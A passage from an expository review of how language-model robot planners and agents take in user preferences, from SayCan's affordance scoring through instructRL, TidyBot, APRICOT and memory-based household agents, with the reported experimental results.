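The training data also reflects a few preferences about how the robot carries out a task. Human raters marked episodes in which the robot hit something or disturbed unrelated objects, and the team excluded those episodes from training. This encourages careful movement, but like BabyAI's built-in preference for speed, it is the same for every user, and users cannot strengthen or weaken it in a request.

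### How an easier option can beat the preferred one

The other structural problem is that SayCan multiplies the language score by the affordance, so a high affordance can make up for a low language score. The robot may then choose an object the user likes less because it is easier to pick up.

Suppose the robot is facing a counter with an apple and a pear on it, and the pear is partly hidden behind a box. The user asks for a piece of fruit, preferably a pear. In a second case, there are only apples, and the user has asked for anything but an apple because of an allergy. The scores below are invented, except the affordance of 0.10 for "done", which is SayCan's real setting.

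| Request | Label | Language score | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit, preferably a pear | Pick up the pear | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.200 |
| | Pick up the apple | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| Anything but an apple | Pick up the apple | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.027 |
| | Done | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

In the first case, the language model rates the pear twice as highly, but the robot picks up the apple. Whether this is a mistake depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. If the language scores measured how much the user valued each fruit, and the robot had only one try, the apple would be the better choice. But a robot that fails to pick up the pear can usually try again. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, three attempts give a 78% chance of getting the pear, and trying for it becomes clearly better. SayCan's product doesn't account for retries because it includes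 only the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

The second case is more serious because the user has ruled the apple out. The language model gives the apple a very low score, but the fixed affordance of 0.10 leaves "done" with an even lower combined score. With these numbers, the robot would stop only if the language model rated stopping more than nine times as highly as picking up the apple. Multiplying the scores treats a firm exclusion and a mild dislike as differing only in degree, and neither can rule out an option unless the option's language score is zero.

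This problem should be less common when the robot starts by looking for an object. The affordances for finding a pear 10 metres away and an apple 3 metres away are 0.90 and 0.97, so the pear needs a language score only 8% higher to be chosen. Once "find a pear" is in the plan, the language model will probably score "pick up the pear" far above the alternatives. The risk is greatest when several suitable objects are already within reach.

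### Inner Monologue: telling the planner what happened

SayCan's language model receives no report on whether a skill worked. If the robot fails to grasp a can, the plan still lists "pick up the coke can" as completed, and the likely next step is to bring the can to the user. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added short reports to the prompt after each step, such as whether the skill succeeded and which objects are in view. The language model can then repeat a step or change the plan.

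They compared this with SayCan in 120 kitchen trials, in some of which a person deliberately made the robot's skills fail. SayCan succeeded in 30.8% of the trials. Adding reports of success or failure raised this to 48.7%, and also adding a list of visible objects raised it to 60.4%. The improvement was largest in tasks that combined driving and handling objects while a person interfered, where success rose from 0% to 75%.

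People supplied the lists of visible objects used to get the 60.4% result. Huang and colleagues also tried two automatic object detectors on ten representative episodes, and the one with the better overall accuracy missed 28% of the objects. Despite the reports of which objects were visible, the language model sometimes proposed skills involving objects that weren't there.

In one version, the robot can also ask about the user's preferences. After each step, the language model chooses whether to continue or ask a question. In one sample conversation in the prompt, the robot asks, "Do you have a preference on what drink you would want?" The user wants something healthier without too much sugar, and the robot picks up tea. In another, the robot finds some kettle chips, asks whether the user wants them, and switches to an apple when the user says no.

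This would deal with several of SayCan's difficulties, since the user could name the object, correct a bad choice before the robot delivers it, or change the request halfway through. But the researchers wrote these conversations as examples for the language model to imitate, and they are not test results. The tests included a request for a caffeinated drink, but only as one of four instructions that were scored together. In demonstrations outside the prompt, the robot copes with a user who changes the task twice, though Huang and colleagues warn that such abilities varied in consistency when the prompt had no similar example.

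### Grounded Decoding: scoring words instead of whole labels

*Grounded Decoding* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2023) removed the planner's fixed list of skills. Its system builds each command one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every possible next token, it multiplies the language model's probability by a score for how well the command, with that token added, fits the scene. "Pick up" scores well if the robot can pick up anything, and the next words narrow the choice to objects within reach.

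Grounded Decoding takes far less computation than scoring every label. On one set of tasks, SayCan processed about 114 times as many tokens as the simplest version of Grounded Decoding, but it succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 50%. A version of Grounded Decoding that kept several candidate commands open at once succeeded 60% of the time, using about four times as many tokens as the simplest version.

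The scene score can be a product of several scores, and one that Huang and colleagues tried represents a preference. Before normalisation, a command that mentions a preferred object gets 0.5 and any other command gets 0.1. In the invented example with the pear and the apple, this would change the products from 0.200 and 0.225 to 0.100 and 0.0225, so the pear would score higher. The apple could still score higher if the product of its other scores were more than five times the pear's. For safety, the same system gives commands involving a knife or a red box a score close to zero, which almost always rules them out. Grounded Decoding can therefore distinguish a mild preference from a firm exclusion, which SayCan's two scores can't do reliably.

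However, the researchers chose the two preferred objects at random and wrote the rule by hand, rather than deriving the preference from the user's sentence. They tested it in a simulated tabletop scene with the request "I'd like some snacks on the right side", using 20 trials per method. A language model with no scene scores succeeded 15% of the time, the simplest version of Grounded Decoding 40%, and the version with several candidates 55%. The language model alone had no information about affordances or about which two objects were preferred. The result shows that a preference already in numerical form can influence a plan, but not how a system would get those numbers from what a person says.

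The kitchen experiments come closer to a stated preference. In them, the language model first writes a thought such as "I will find the [apple]", and an object detector helps choose the word in brackets. SayCan's usual scoring then produces the plan. For requests that didn't name the object, correct planning rose from 33% to 58% and successful execution from 25% to 44%. For requests that did name it, both systems planned correctly 85% of the time and executed successfully 57% of the time.

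One of the ten unclear requests was for "a soda that is not coke, and a fruit", and in a published example the robot's written reasoning includes a Pepsi and an apple. SayCan often got exclusions like "not coke" wrong. The other nine requests contain no exclusion, so the gain of 25 percentage points mostly reflects better handling of vague words such as "snack". The method added written reasoning and an object detector together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

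Grounded Decoding still sends its commands to a separate policy. In the tabletop experiments, that policy had learned from instructions of the form "pick up [x] and place it on [y]". The planner could now produce the words "by the stem", but the policy's training data hadn't taught it how to follow them. Later systems let the planner send a wider range of commands. Hi Robot, for example, kept two levels but sent free-form text to a VLA. At Google, PaLM-E, a vision-language model from March 2023, also wrote commands for a smaller model to carry out. According to Lee, the RT-2 team then dropped the smaller model and trained PaLM-E to control the robot directly.

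## Turning a stated preference into a training signal

SayCan's users could influence which skill the robot ran but not how its arm moved, because the policies controlling the arm were trained before anyone made a request. Another approach uses the user's request during training. A language model turns the request into a training signal, such as a bias towards certain actions, new labels for old experience or a scoring rule. This can convey preferences that no list of skills includes, such as how firmly to wipe a table.

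### Choosing between equally good conventions

*Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) introduces its method, instructRL, with a small game. Alice and Bob have five balls in front of them, each worth +1 or −1. Alice can see the values but can only say a number from one to five. Bob is blindfolded, and either picks up a ball or ends the game. Any ball he picks up goes back on the table with a value of −1.

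Most people would want Bob to pick the ball Alice names and to stop when she repeats a number. But two agents that learn the game together can settle on any code, such as one in which "four" means ball two, and still get a perfect score with each other. A human partner would be confused. All these codes earn the same reward, so wanting the obvious one is purely a preference.

In instructRL, a language model receives the instruction ("I should select the same number as my partner") and a description of what the partner just did. It then gives a probability for each action the agent could take. These probabilities form the prior, *p*(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*). The agent learns by reinforcement learning as usual, except that it picks the action with the highest value of

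*Q*(*o*, *a*) + λ log *p*(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*).

*Q* is the agent's current estimate of the total reward that will follow action *a*, and λ is the weight on the prior. With λ = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The prior changes which action the agent takes but adds nothing to the reward, so *Q* still estimates points in the game.

Hu and Sadigh also built a version for PPO, another common learning algorithm, which adjusts the action probabilities directly. It maximises the expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the agent's action probabilities are from the prior. (They print this objective with a plus sign, which would reward moving away from the prior, but their training loss has the right sign.)

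In the ball game, with λ = 0.25, Bob learned the obvious code in all ten training runs. The prompt for the language model, GPT-J, contained only Alice's latest number, so the model's output couldn't indicate when to stop, and Bob learned that from the points.

### Two ways to play Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. The two players try to play the cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to tell the partner which cards have a certain colour or rank. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

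A hint may mean "play this card" or "keep this card because we'll need it". Experienced players often agree that colour hints mean "play" and rank hints mean "keep". The opposite convention works equally well if both players use it.

Hu and Sadigh wrote one instruction for each convention. For every combination of a partner's last move and a possible reply, they asked GPT-3.5 whether the agent should make that reply. An action scored 1 if GPT-3.5 gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", and 0 otherwise. A softmax function then turned the scores into the prior. They did this once, before training. The whole project cost about $200 in language model fees.

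The size of λ determines how many points the agent will give up to follow the instruction. In the Q-learning version, log *p* is 1 higher for a "yes" action than for a "no" action. Training started with λ = 0.15, so the agent preferred a "yes" action unless another action's estimated value was at least 0.15 points higher. Hu and Sadigh halved λ after every 50,000 training batches, and by the last of five stages a "yes" action had an advantage of less than 0.01 points. The players still kept to the convention, presumably because both relied on it by then and either would lose points by abandoning it alone.

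This makes the instruction a tie-breaker, which works for choosing between equally good conventions but not for a user who is willing to lose two points to have things done their way. The user can't change λ by rewording the request, just as they can't change the constant 0.9 in BabyAI's reward. For example, "preferably" and "always" have the same effect if GPT-3.5 answers "yes" to both.

Following an instruction barely lowered the agents' scores. Playing with copies of themselves, the Q-learning agents scored 23.78 with the colour instruction, 23.92 with the rank instruction and 23.96 with none. The instructed agents also relied much more on the kind of hint that their instruction linked to playing a card.

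Ten people then played one game with each of three agents: the ordinary Q-learning agent, an instructed agent whose instruction they hadn't seen, and the other instructed agent after reading its instruction. The last column below can be calculated from the other two because a lost game scores zero.

| Partner | Mean score | Games lost | Mean score in games not lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning agent | 9.8 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
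| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.8 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.7 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

Training on an instruction didn't by itself make the agent a better partner. People did better when they knew the instruction, almost entirely because they lost fewer games. No participants read a description of the ordinary agent's habits, so some of the benefit might come from having any description at all. The result shows that the agent's behaviour matched the instruction closely enough for a stranger to rely on it. It doesn't quite show that people can get the partner they ask for, because the participants didn't choose the convention.

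GPT-3.5 answered every question correctly when the instruction was detailed and had quotation marks around the key words. With a shorter version, it got about 3% of the 3,852 questions wrong. Most of the errors with the colour instruction came after a rank hint, when GPT-3.5 sometimes said to play the hinted card. Agents trained on these flawed answers scored 23.75 points when paired with agents trained on the correct ones, almost the same as the 23.80 for pairs that both had correct answers. When Hu and Sadigh flipped answers at random, 10–15% could be wrong before scores fell noticeably.

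This robustness probably doesn't extend to preferences between conventions that score equally well. Training on the game's reward corrects only misreadings that lose points. If GPT-3.5 had swapped "colour" and "rank" throughout, the agent would have learned the wrong convention and still scored about 24, so the reward would not have revealed the mistake.

### Relabelling old experience

A sentence can also change the data an agent learns from. If an agent is told to lift a toy plane and picks up a banana instead, it has still demonstrated how to follow the instruction "lift a banana." Hindsight experience replay (2017) uses such failures by replacing the original goal with the one the agent reached. When the goal is an instruction in plain language, something has to write the new instruction. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues,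 2023) used Flamingo, a vision-language model from DeepMind, to do this.

Their agent moved around a simulated 3D house. It could already lift things, but its training data excluded every episode that mentioned the words the researchers planned to teach. They told it to "lift an object" about 10,000 times, showed Flamingo the final image of each attempt, and used Flamingo's answer as the new instruction. The agent then trained by imitation on its own relabelled attempts.

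The question Flamingo was asked determined what the agent learned. Asking "What is this object?" taught the agent names, and asking "What color is this object?" taught it colours from the same attempts. To teach a preference, the researchers asked, "Would John Doe like this?" The prompt stated his tastes and included three labelled example images of each of the ten objects. A "yes" became "an object John Doe likes" and a "no" became "an object John Doe hates".

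When John Doe liked food and disliked toys, the retrained agent lifted the right kind of object 76.7% of the time. When his tastes mixed those categories (he liked robots, planes, carrots, lemons and bananas, but not cars or grapes), the figure was 64.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the second result is consistent with an agent that applied the preference 28% of the time and guessed otherwise. The method can train an agent on an arbitrary preference, but in this test the agent learned it poorly. The method also reduced the preference to two groups, so it couldn't represent John Doe liking lemons more than carrots.

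Some of the trouble came from Flamingo misclassifying images. When asked whether an object was food or a toy, it often labeled the fruit a toy because the computer-generated fruit looked like toy fruit. Example images for this question raised the agent's success rate from 60.8% to about 85%.

When the task was to learn object names, however, adding examples lowered the agent's success rate from 64.4% to 52.9%, even though the share of labels containing the correct name rose from 54.7% to 77.2%. Without examples, most of Flamingo's wrong labels were phrases that matched none of the ten objects, and these did little harm. With examples, it gave one of the ten names even when its confidence was low, and a wrong name teaches the agent to lift the wrong object. Discarding the half of the labels in which Flamingo was least confident raised success to 78.6%. For someone teaching a robot about an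 allergy, a labeller that leaves out doubtful cases would therefore be safer than one that always answers.

Flamingo received only the last image of each attempt, so it could label which object the agent had lifted but not how. Sumers and colleagues suggest labelling pairs of images or whole videos instead.

### Finding a preference the user didn't mention

People leave a lot out of their instructions. Someone who says "throw away the can" may also want the robot to keep a dripping can away from a laptop. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) try to infer these unstated preferences from demonstrations that the instruction doesn't fully explain.

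This approach builds on an earlier method in which a language model reads the instruction and a list of the objects in view, then decides which ones matter. The robot's policy receives information about only those objects. This helps it learn from few demonstrations, since irrelevant objects, such as a flower on the table, can't mislead it. But if the instruction is to throw away a can, the method also hides a laptop because it has nothing to do with the task, so the policy can't learn to avoid it.

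The new method compares pairs of demonstrations of the same instruction. Suppose the user walks the robot straight over a shirt on the floor in one demonstration, and around a drill in the other. The two paths differ by more than a set threshold, yet the instruction alone marks the same objects as relevant in both scenes, so the method treats the difference as a sign of an unstated preference. It then gives GPT-4 descriptions of the two starting scenes and asks which preferences could explain the difference and how probable each one is.

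The robot then asks the user for help only if the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, exceeds 1.0. If GPT-4 gives "avoid electronics" 90% and one alternative 10%, the entropy is well below 1 and the robot accepts the first explanation. With four equally likely candidates, the entropy is above 1 and the robot asks the user to state the preference in words. GPT-4 then picks the relevant objects again with the preference in the prompt, and the policy trains on what remains visible.

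In nine simulated scenarios with preferences that most people share, such as keeping food away from a hot stove, the method tended to beat the version without preferences, but the difference was statistically significant in only four. In a study of personal preferences, such as a favourite food, policies trained on 12 participants' answers did better than policies trained on GPT-4's best guess. The participants also found it much less effort to describe a preference than to edit a list of relevant objects. On a real four-legged robot with an arm, a policy trained on demonstrations of avoiding a drill also avoided a laptop. Peng and colleagues give no success rate for the real robot, but say that most of its failures came from poor descriptions of the objects in the camera image.

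The preference here only determines what the robot takes into account. GPT-4's input shows that the behaviour changed but not how, so its output is the same for "stay half a metre from the laptop" and "stay just clear of it", and the robot has to get the distance from the demonstrations.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to learning a reward. A robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person, and the user may say only "Stay away". A language model compares the user's demonstration with the shortest path and suggests what the user meant to avoid. In tests with six simple preferences, its suggestions included the correct interpretation 76.4% of the time.

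The language model also marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Deleting the numbers it marked irrelevant worked badly, because one mistake could remove something the robot needed. Hwang and colleagues got better results by keeping all the numbers and adding a penalty during training whenever a change in a number marked irrelevant changed the reward. The demonstrations can then outweigh a wrong mark. On average, a method that used the sentence only as an extra input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well.

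### Rewards written by language models

In 2023 two groups had language models write the scoring rule. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of ready-made reward terms, each with a target and a weight. One term might penalise the distance between a robot dog's paw and a target height. If the user says "Lift it even higher", GPT-4 raises the target. The user has given a how-level instruction that includes a degree ("even higher").

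A planning program then searches for movements that score well, repeating the search many times a second in a simulator, so the user sees the result without waiting for a policy to train. The system handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a version of Code as Policies with a fixed set of basic movements. The system could only combine terms that someone had written beforehand, and Yu and colleagues give "walk gracefully" as an example of a request that is hard to describe precisely enough.

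*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) dropped the ready-made reward terms and had GPT-4 write the reward as free-form code. It trained a policy on each candidate, then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results to use in revising the code. With five searches of five rounds and 16 candidates a round, one task could involve 400 reward functions. The final rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

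In one experiment, a person replaced the automatic summary with comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The resulting gait was slower and steadier than the one Eureka had found by maximising the task's score. It scored lower, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it. Each round of comments required more training before the person could see whether it had helped.

### A scale from gentle to firm

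If training is too slow to repeat for every request, designers can prepare a range of behaviour in advance and use the user's sentence only to choose within that range. *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks where touch matters.

During training, a network called the style encoder compresses each demonstration into a single number, *z*, and the policy learns to reproduce the demonstration from the robot's observations and *z*. A second training objective keeps the scale even. For two demonstrations *i* and *j* it penalises

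(|*z*<sub>i</sub> − *z*<sub>j</sub>| − β*d*<sub>ij</sub>)²

where *d*<sub>ij</sub> is the average distance between the two recorded movements and β is a constant that training also adjusts. If one wipe differs from another twice as much as from a third, it should also be twice as far away on the scale. People have to label only the two ends, for example "gentle" and "firm".

When a user makes a request, a language model (GPT-4o mini) receives the two labels, the range and the current value of *z*, and replies with a new value. For example, "Fold a bit more loosely than before" moves *z* towards the loose end. The researchers' prompt sets "a bit" at 10–20% of the range and "much more" at 30–40%.

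Robledo and colleagues tested TacStyle on a simulated arm wiping a table and on a real arm folding a T-shirt together with a person. They compared it with policies that take the sentence directly as input, and measured how far each result was from the intended pressure or tightness. The direct policies did about as well as TacStyle when every style in the training data was labeled, but did worst of all when only the two extremes were. These policies also failed at relative requests, soon settling on much the same tightness whether the prompt was "more tightly" or "more loosely".

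This comparison helps explain why policies that take a sentence as input have trouble with degrees. A phrase like "a bit more" doesn't correspond to a fixed movement, so demonstrations labelled one at a time can't teach it. TacStyle uses a language model to interpret the phrase and calculate a number, and gives the policy only the resulting number. π0.7, a VLA from 2026, also receives manner separately from the task, as labels for speed and quality.

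TacStyle has one scale per policy, so it can't follow "wipe firmly but slowly". If the demonstrations had varied in speed as well as pressure, a single number would have had to represent both. Another language model wrote all the test requests, and real users' requests would probably be vaguer.

### The cost of a new sentence

TacStyle needs new demonstrations for preferences outside the range it was trained for. The other methods that train a policy need more training for almost any new preference. Sumers and colleagues could reuse the same 10,000 attempts for both versions of John Doe, but they had to relabel them with Flamingo and retrain the agent. An instructRL agent trains on 250,000 batches of 128 Hanabi games to learn one convention.

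As a shortcut, Hu and Sadigh took an ordinary Q-learning agent that was already trained and added the prior only when it chose its moves. When this agent was paired with one trained on the colour instruction, its score rose from 21.86 to 22.04 at the best setting of λ, and the gain with the rank instruction was just as small. When it played with a copy of itself, its score fell steadily as λ grew. The likely reason is that its *Q* values were still based on a partner who followed the old habits.

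A user could change the convention in the middle of a game if a language model chose the moves itself. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, had 17 language models choose the moves in Hanabi. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, even though a team that lost all its lives kept the points it had. The strongest specialised programs average more than 23. The language models were mostly from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Grok-3-mini, so current ones may well do better.

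Putting a convention into the prompt doesn't guarantee good teamwork either. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 with and without a written set of human conventions. The best results came from off-belief learning, a training method that used no human data and had also produced instructRL's starting policy.

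## Household robots that learn one person's preferences

A SayCan user who wanted a favourite drink had to mention it in the request. A household robot would be more useful if its owner had to explain only once where the socks go. Since 2023, researchers have mostly worked toward this by storing preferences as text, which a language model reads along with each new request.

### From examples to a rule

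In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) built a mobile robot that picks things up off the floor and puts them where a particular person wants them. The person first gives a few examples, such as a yellow shirt and white socks that go in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt that go in the closet. A version of GPT-3 summarises these examples as a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes go in the closet. A second prompt gives it the rule and a list of new objects, and it assigns black socks and navy socks to the closet, and a white shirt and a beige shirt to the drawer.

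Writing the rule down helps the model follow this person's preferences. When the same model had to place the new clothes directly from the examples, it put the dark socks in the drawer and the beige shirt in the closet, which is sensible but not how this person stores clothes.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 96 text-only scenarios, with two examples and two new objects for each storage place.

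| What the language model had to go on | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Common sense only | 45.6% |
| The examples | 78.5% |
| The examples and its own summary of them | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

An older version of GPT-3 scored only 75.7% with its own summaries, because it tended to list the example objects instead of identifying what they had in common.

On the real robot, the rule also made objects easier to recognise. If the rule mentions only light and dark clothes, the image classifier has just two categories to tell apart. The classifier was right 95.5% of the time when it chose among the rule's categories, compared with 52.3% when it chose among the names of all the test objects.

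The robot put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. Its overhead camera found 92.5% of them, and the classifier recognised 95.5% of those. The language model chose the right place for every recognised object, and the robot carried out the movement 96.2% of the time, so all the failures came from finding, recognising or moving objects. The robot could also learn whether to place an object or toss it, but only because the researchers had programmed both movements.

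In a survey, 40 people compared TidyBot's placements with those of a method that matched each new object to the most similar example. They preferred TidyBot's in 46.9% of cases and the other method's in 19.1%, and had no preference in the rest. However, they judged how well the placements fitted examples from the benchmark, not how well they fitted their own habits.

### When the examples fit several rules

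The four clothing examples also fit another rule, which puts all socks and light shirts in the drawer and dark shirts in the closet. The two rules differ only in where they put dark socks. TidyBot picks one rule without asking the user.

In *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024), a robot puts groceries in a fridge after two demonstrations and can ask the user about their preferences. A language model proposes five rules that fit the demonstrations, and a planner makes a plan for each. If one plan works well enough under all the likely rules, the robot carries it out. In the clothing example, it could put away a white shirt and white socks without asking, since they go in the drawer under both rules.

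If no plan is good enough, the system chooses from 20 yes-or-no questions written by the language model. It asks the one whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty, measured by entropy, and uses the answer to update the probability of each rule. For example, if there are black socks on the floor, the answer to "Do dark socks go in the closet?" would settle where they go.

In 100 simulated cases, APRICOT found a correct rule 58% of the time and asked 2.15 questions on average. TidyBot's approach of summarising the examples without asking questions was right 35% of the time. A language model that decided for itself what to ask and when to stop was right 39% of the time, but asked more than three times as many questions as APRICOT. All these figures are well below TidyBot's 91.2%, partly because a rule counts as correct here only if it produces a perfect plan, while TidyBot's score gives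 credit for each object placed correctly.

The questions help only if the right rule is among the five candidates the language model generates. Otherwise, the robot will choose the best of five wrong rules.

### Four ways to fail

Suppose a user has told the robot, "After a run I have a banana." When the user next comes back from a run, the robot may fail to recall the remark. It may recall the remark but not apply it, and bring toast because many people eat toast. It may generalise too far and bring a banana after every short walk. Or the user may come back from a run and ask for toast, which conflicts with the earlier preference. The robot then has to work out whether the user wants toast this once or from now on.

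All of these count only as the wrong food in a success rate. To tell them apart, researchers have to control what the robot has in memory and what it is asked to do.

### Preferences that are not recalled

In *Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions*, Lee, Park and Lee (May 2026) tested whether an agent could use earlier conversations to find the object a user meant. The agent moves through a simulated house and succeeds if it stops within two metres of the right object. For one user, "trip to-go" means a backpack that an earlier request linked to weekend trips, while for another it means a pair of headphones. GPT-5 wrote these personal details, and people checked them.

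The POLAR system breaks each past interaction into short statements, each with one fact about an object. It retrieves the five statements closest in meaning to the new request and follows their links to possible objects. The researchers compared POLAR with giving the agent no history, and with giving it 15 unprocessed interactions that always included the one it needed.

| What the test requires | GPT-5: no history / raw history / POLAR | Gemini 2.5 Flash: no history / raw history / POLAR |
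|---|---|---|
| Using one past interaction | 8.33% / 24.39% / 24.49% | 10.00% / 24.14% / 30.56% |
| Combining two or three | 6.25% / 18.42% / 20.59% | 16.67% / 22.73% / 26.67% |
| Choosing among similar objects | 25.00% / 25.00% / 37.50% | 10.00% / 25.00% / 25.00% |
| Keeping up with changes | 4.55% / 7.69% / 13.51% | 23.33% / 23.34% / 28.12% |

Access to past interactions usually helped much more than organising them. With GPT-5, POLAR did no better than the raw history when one interaction was enough. Its lead of 37.5% to 25% among similar objects may not be meaningful, since one extra success in eight trials would produce it.

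Most trials failed even with POLAR, and many of the failures probably had more to do with navigation than with memory. POLAR also keeps notes on earlier searches, such as which rooms proved unpromising. Adding these notes to the retrieved instructions raised success from 31.1% to 36.2% by improving how POLAR searched the house rather than what it knew about the user.

Lee and colleagues therefore measured recall separately, as how often each method retrieved the information needed. Retrieval from POLAR's short statements did better than two standard search methods applied to the raw interactions. A long record of an errand contains a lot of irrelevant detail, which makes the user's remark harder to find.

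### Preferences that are recalled but not applied

*Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) studies how well a robot uses memories of a user's preferences when it doesn't have to retrieve them itself. In its benchmark, MEMENTO, a simulated robot does the same task twice in the same house. The first instruction explains everything, including which mug is the user's favourite. The second mentions only "my favorite mug", and a similar mug stands nearby. The robot always gets the memory it needs, along with four others when the task requires only one. Its perception and movement are perfect, so the difference between the two success rates mainly reflects how well the language model uses the memories.

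| Language model | Full instruction | One memory needed | Two memories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% |

Part of the drop with two memories is expected, because the model has two chances to fail. If GPT-4o had an independent 85.1% chance of using each memory correctly, it would get both right 72% of the time. For Llama, the same calculation gives 44%, far above the actual 8.3%, so the second memory seems to have interfered with its use of the first. These models date from 2024, and current ones may do considerably better.

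The models were good at identifying a particular object, such as a favourite mug, but had much more trouble with routines involving several objects and places. When asked to set up "playtime", one agent relied on common sense and put the toys on a table in the TV room, although the memory in its prompt specified a bench. The agent also ignored the memory when asked for an "afternoon refresh", but it correctly fetched a jug and a cup because this user's habit was an ordinary one. Agents could therefore do well on a test made up of ordinary habits without using the user's preferences.

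The models performed worse when given more memories, even though the right one was always included. But when the benchmark's search had to find the right memory unaided, it succeeded 86.1% of the time when retrieving three memories and 96.5% when retrieving five. Retrieving more memories therefore makes the robot more likely to have the preference but less likely to use it. Storing personal facts in a separate, structured profile improved the results for all the models.

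The POLAR study found a similar gap between having a memory and using it. Even when both POLAR and the raw-history method had the right memory, POLAR succeeded more often.

### Preferences that are generalised too far

A preference may hold only in some situations, or only for a while. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, February 2026) gives the example of Kate, whose favourite drink is Coke. The agent learns this by asking her. The next day she is sleepy and would rather have tea, but the agent brings Coke again, so she corrects it. Later it brings her tea when she is sleepy, but by then she has switched to coffee.

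The agent stores preferences as short notes. It can ask a question before acting if its notes don't make clear what the user wants, and the user can correct it afterwards. A language model then rewrites the most similar note or adds a new one. The researchers tested this with 40 simulated users making requests at home or in an office. Each user had a basic preference with many exceptions, often ones that would be hard to guess from common sense. The agent went through a round of learning and a test, then every user's preferences changed and it repeated both steps. The tests used new requests and gave the agent no feedback.

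| Agent | First test | Test after preferences changed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Accepts corrections afterwards | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the user's preferences changed, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than one with no memory. Its outdated notes still gave a clear answer about what the user wanted, so it stopped asking. Outdated notes don't always do more harm than good, though. In a parallel test on online shopping, the agent that could only ask questions scored 56.0% after the change, against 27.0% for the agent with no memory.

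The agent with no memory improved by 12.5 percentage points between the tests, which suggests that the new preferences were easier to guess. The agent that used both kinds of feedback may therefore have adapted less fully than its steady score implies.

Liang and colleagues also analyse the problem mathematically. Suppose a user makes *T* requests and changes preferences *K* times. The number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *T* if the agent never accepts corrections, but grows in proportion to *K* if one correction after each change is enough to update it. With two changes in 100 requests, the agent that accepts corrections would make about two mistakes.

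In the experiment, however, the best agent got about 30% of the test requests wrong. One likely reason is that a correction covers less than the proof assumes. For example, learning that Kate wants tea when she is sleepy doesn't establish what she wants when she is cold. The success rate also doesn't separate errors caused by rules applied too broadly from those caused by missing or outdated notes.

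TidyBot's rules placed 91.8% of the original example objects correctly and 91.2% of the new ones. If the rules had fitted the examples but worked poorly on new objects, the second figure would have been much lower. Most of the errors must therefore have come from rules that didn't describe the examples properly.

### Preferences that conflict with a new instruction

If someone who usually wants onions in a sandwich says "no onions today", the robot should leave them out today and include them again tomorrow. In *CarryOn*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a robot system to make this distinction. They instruct its planner to save lasting preferences in a user profile and keep temporary requests in the current conversation. After each task, a language model reviews the conversation for lasting preferences that the planner missed. If the user changes or withdraws a preference, the system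 replaces or deletes the old entry.

In CarryOn's main example, a vegetarian says only "Serve me food." The robot looks under a cover where it remembers a carrot, and if it finds meat there instead, it has to change its plan. The user's profile supplies the dietary preference missing from the request, so the two don't conflict. CarryOn's headline figures measure physical reliability. It reduced the share of simulated trials with unsafe contact from 52.6% to 6.1%, and raised the rate of recovery from failures such as dropped objects from 13% to 80%. Neither figure measures how reliably it distinguishes a lasting preference ("no onions") from a temporary one ("no onions today").

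LIBERO-PeRM includes tasks in which two preferences conflict or a preference conflicts with the task. Li and colleagues found that VLAs could learn single preferences from demonstrations but still had difficulty with conflicts. Each prompt gives the task and the preference together under separate labels, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can judge if a new request should override something the user said last month.

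A preference can also conflict with the space available. In tests based on nine real fridge scenarios, Wang and colleagues had APRICOT's planner check whether each item would fit. When a pepper and a pineapple were too big to share the bottom shelf, the planner moved the pepper to the top shelf. In the hardest scenarios, it found room for 96% of the items and satisfied the preference for 89%. These figures are based on the preference that APRICOT inferred, which may not have been the user's real one.

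Physical conflicts are easier to score because an item either fits or doesn't. *RobotValues* (2026) uses household scenarios in which reasonable people could disagree about what the robot should do, so there may be no single correct answer to compare the robot's choice with.

### What real users add

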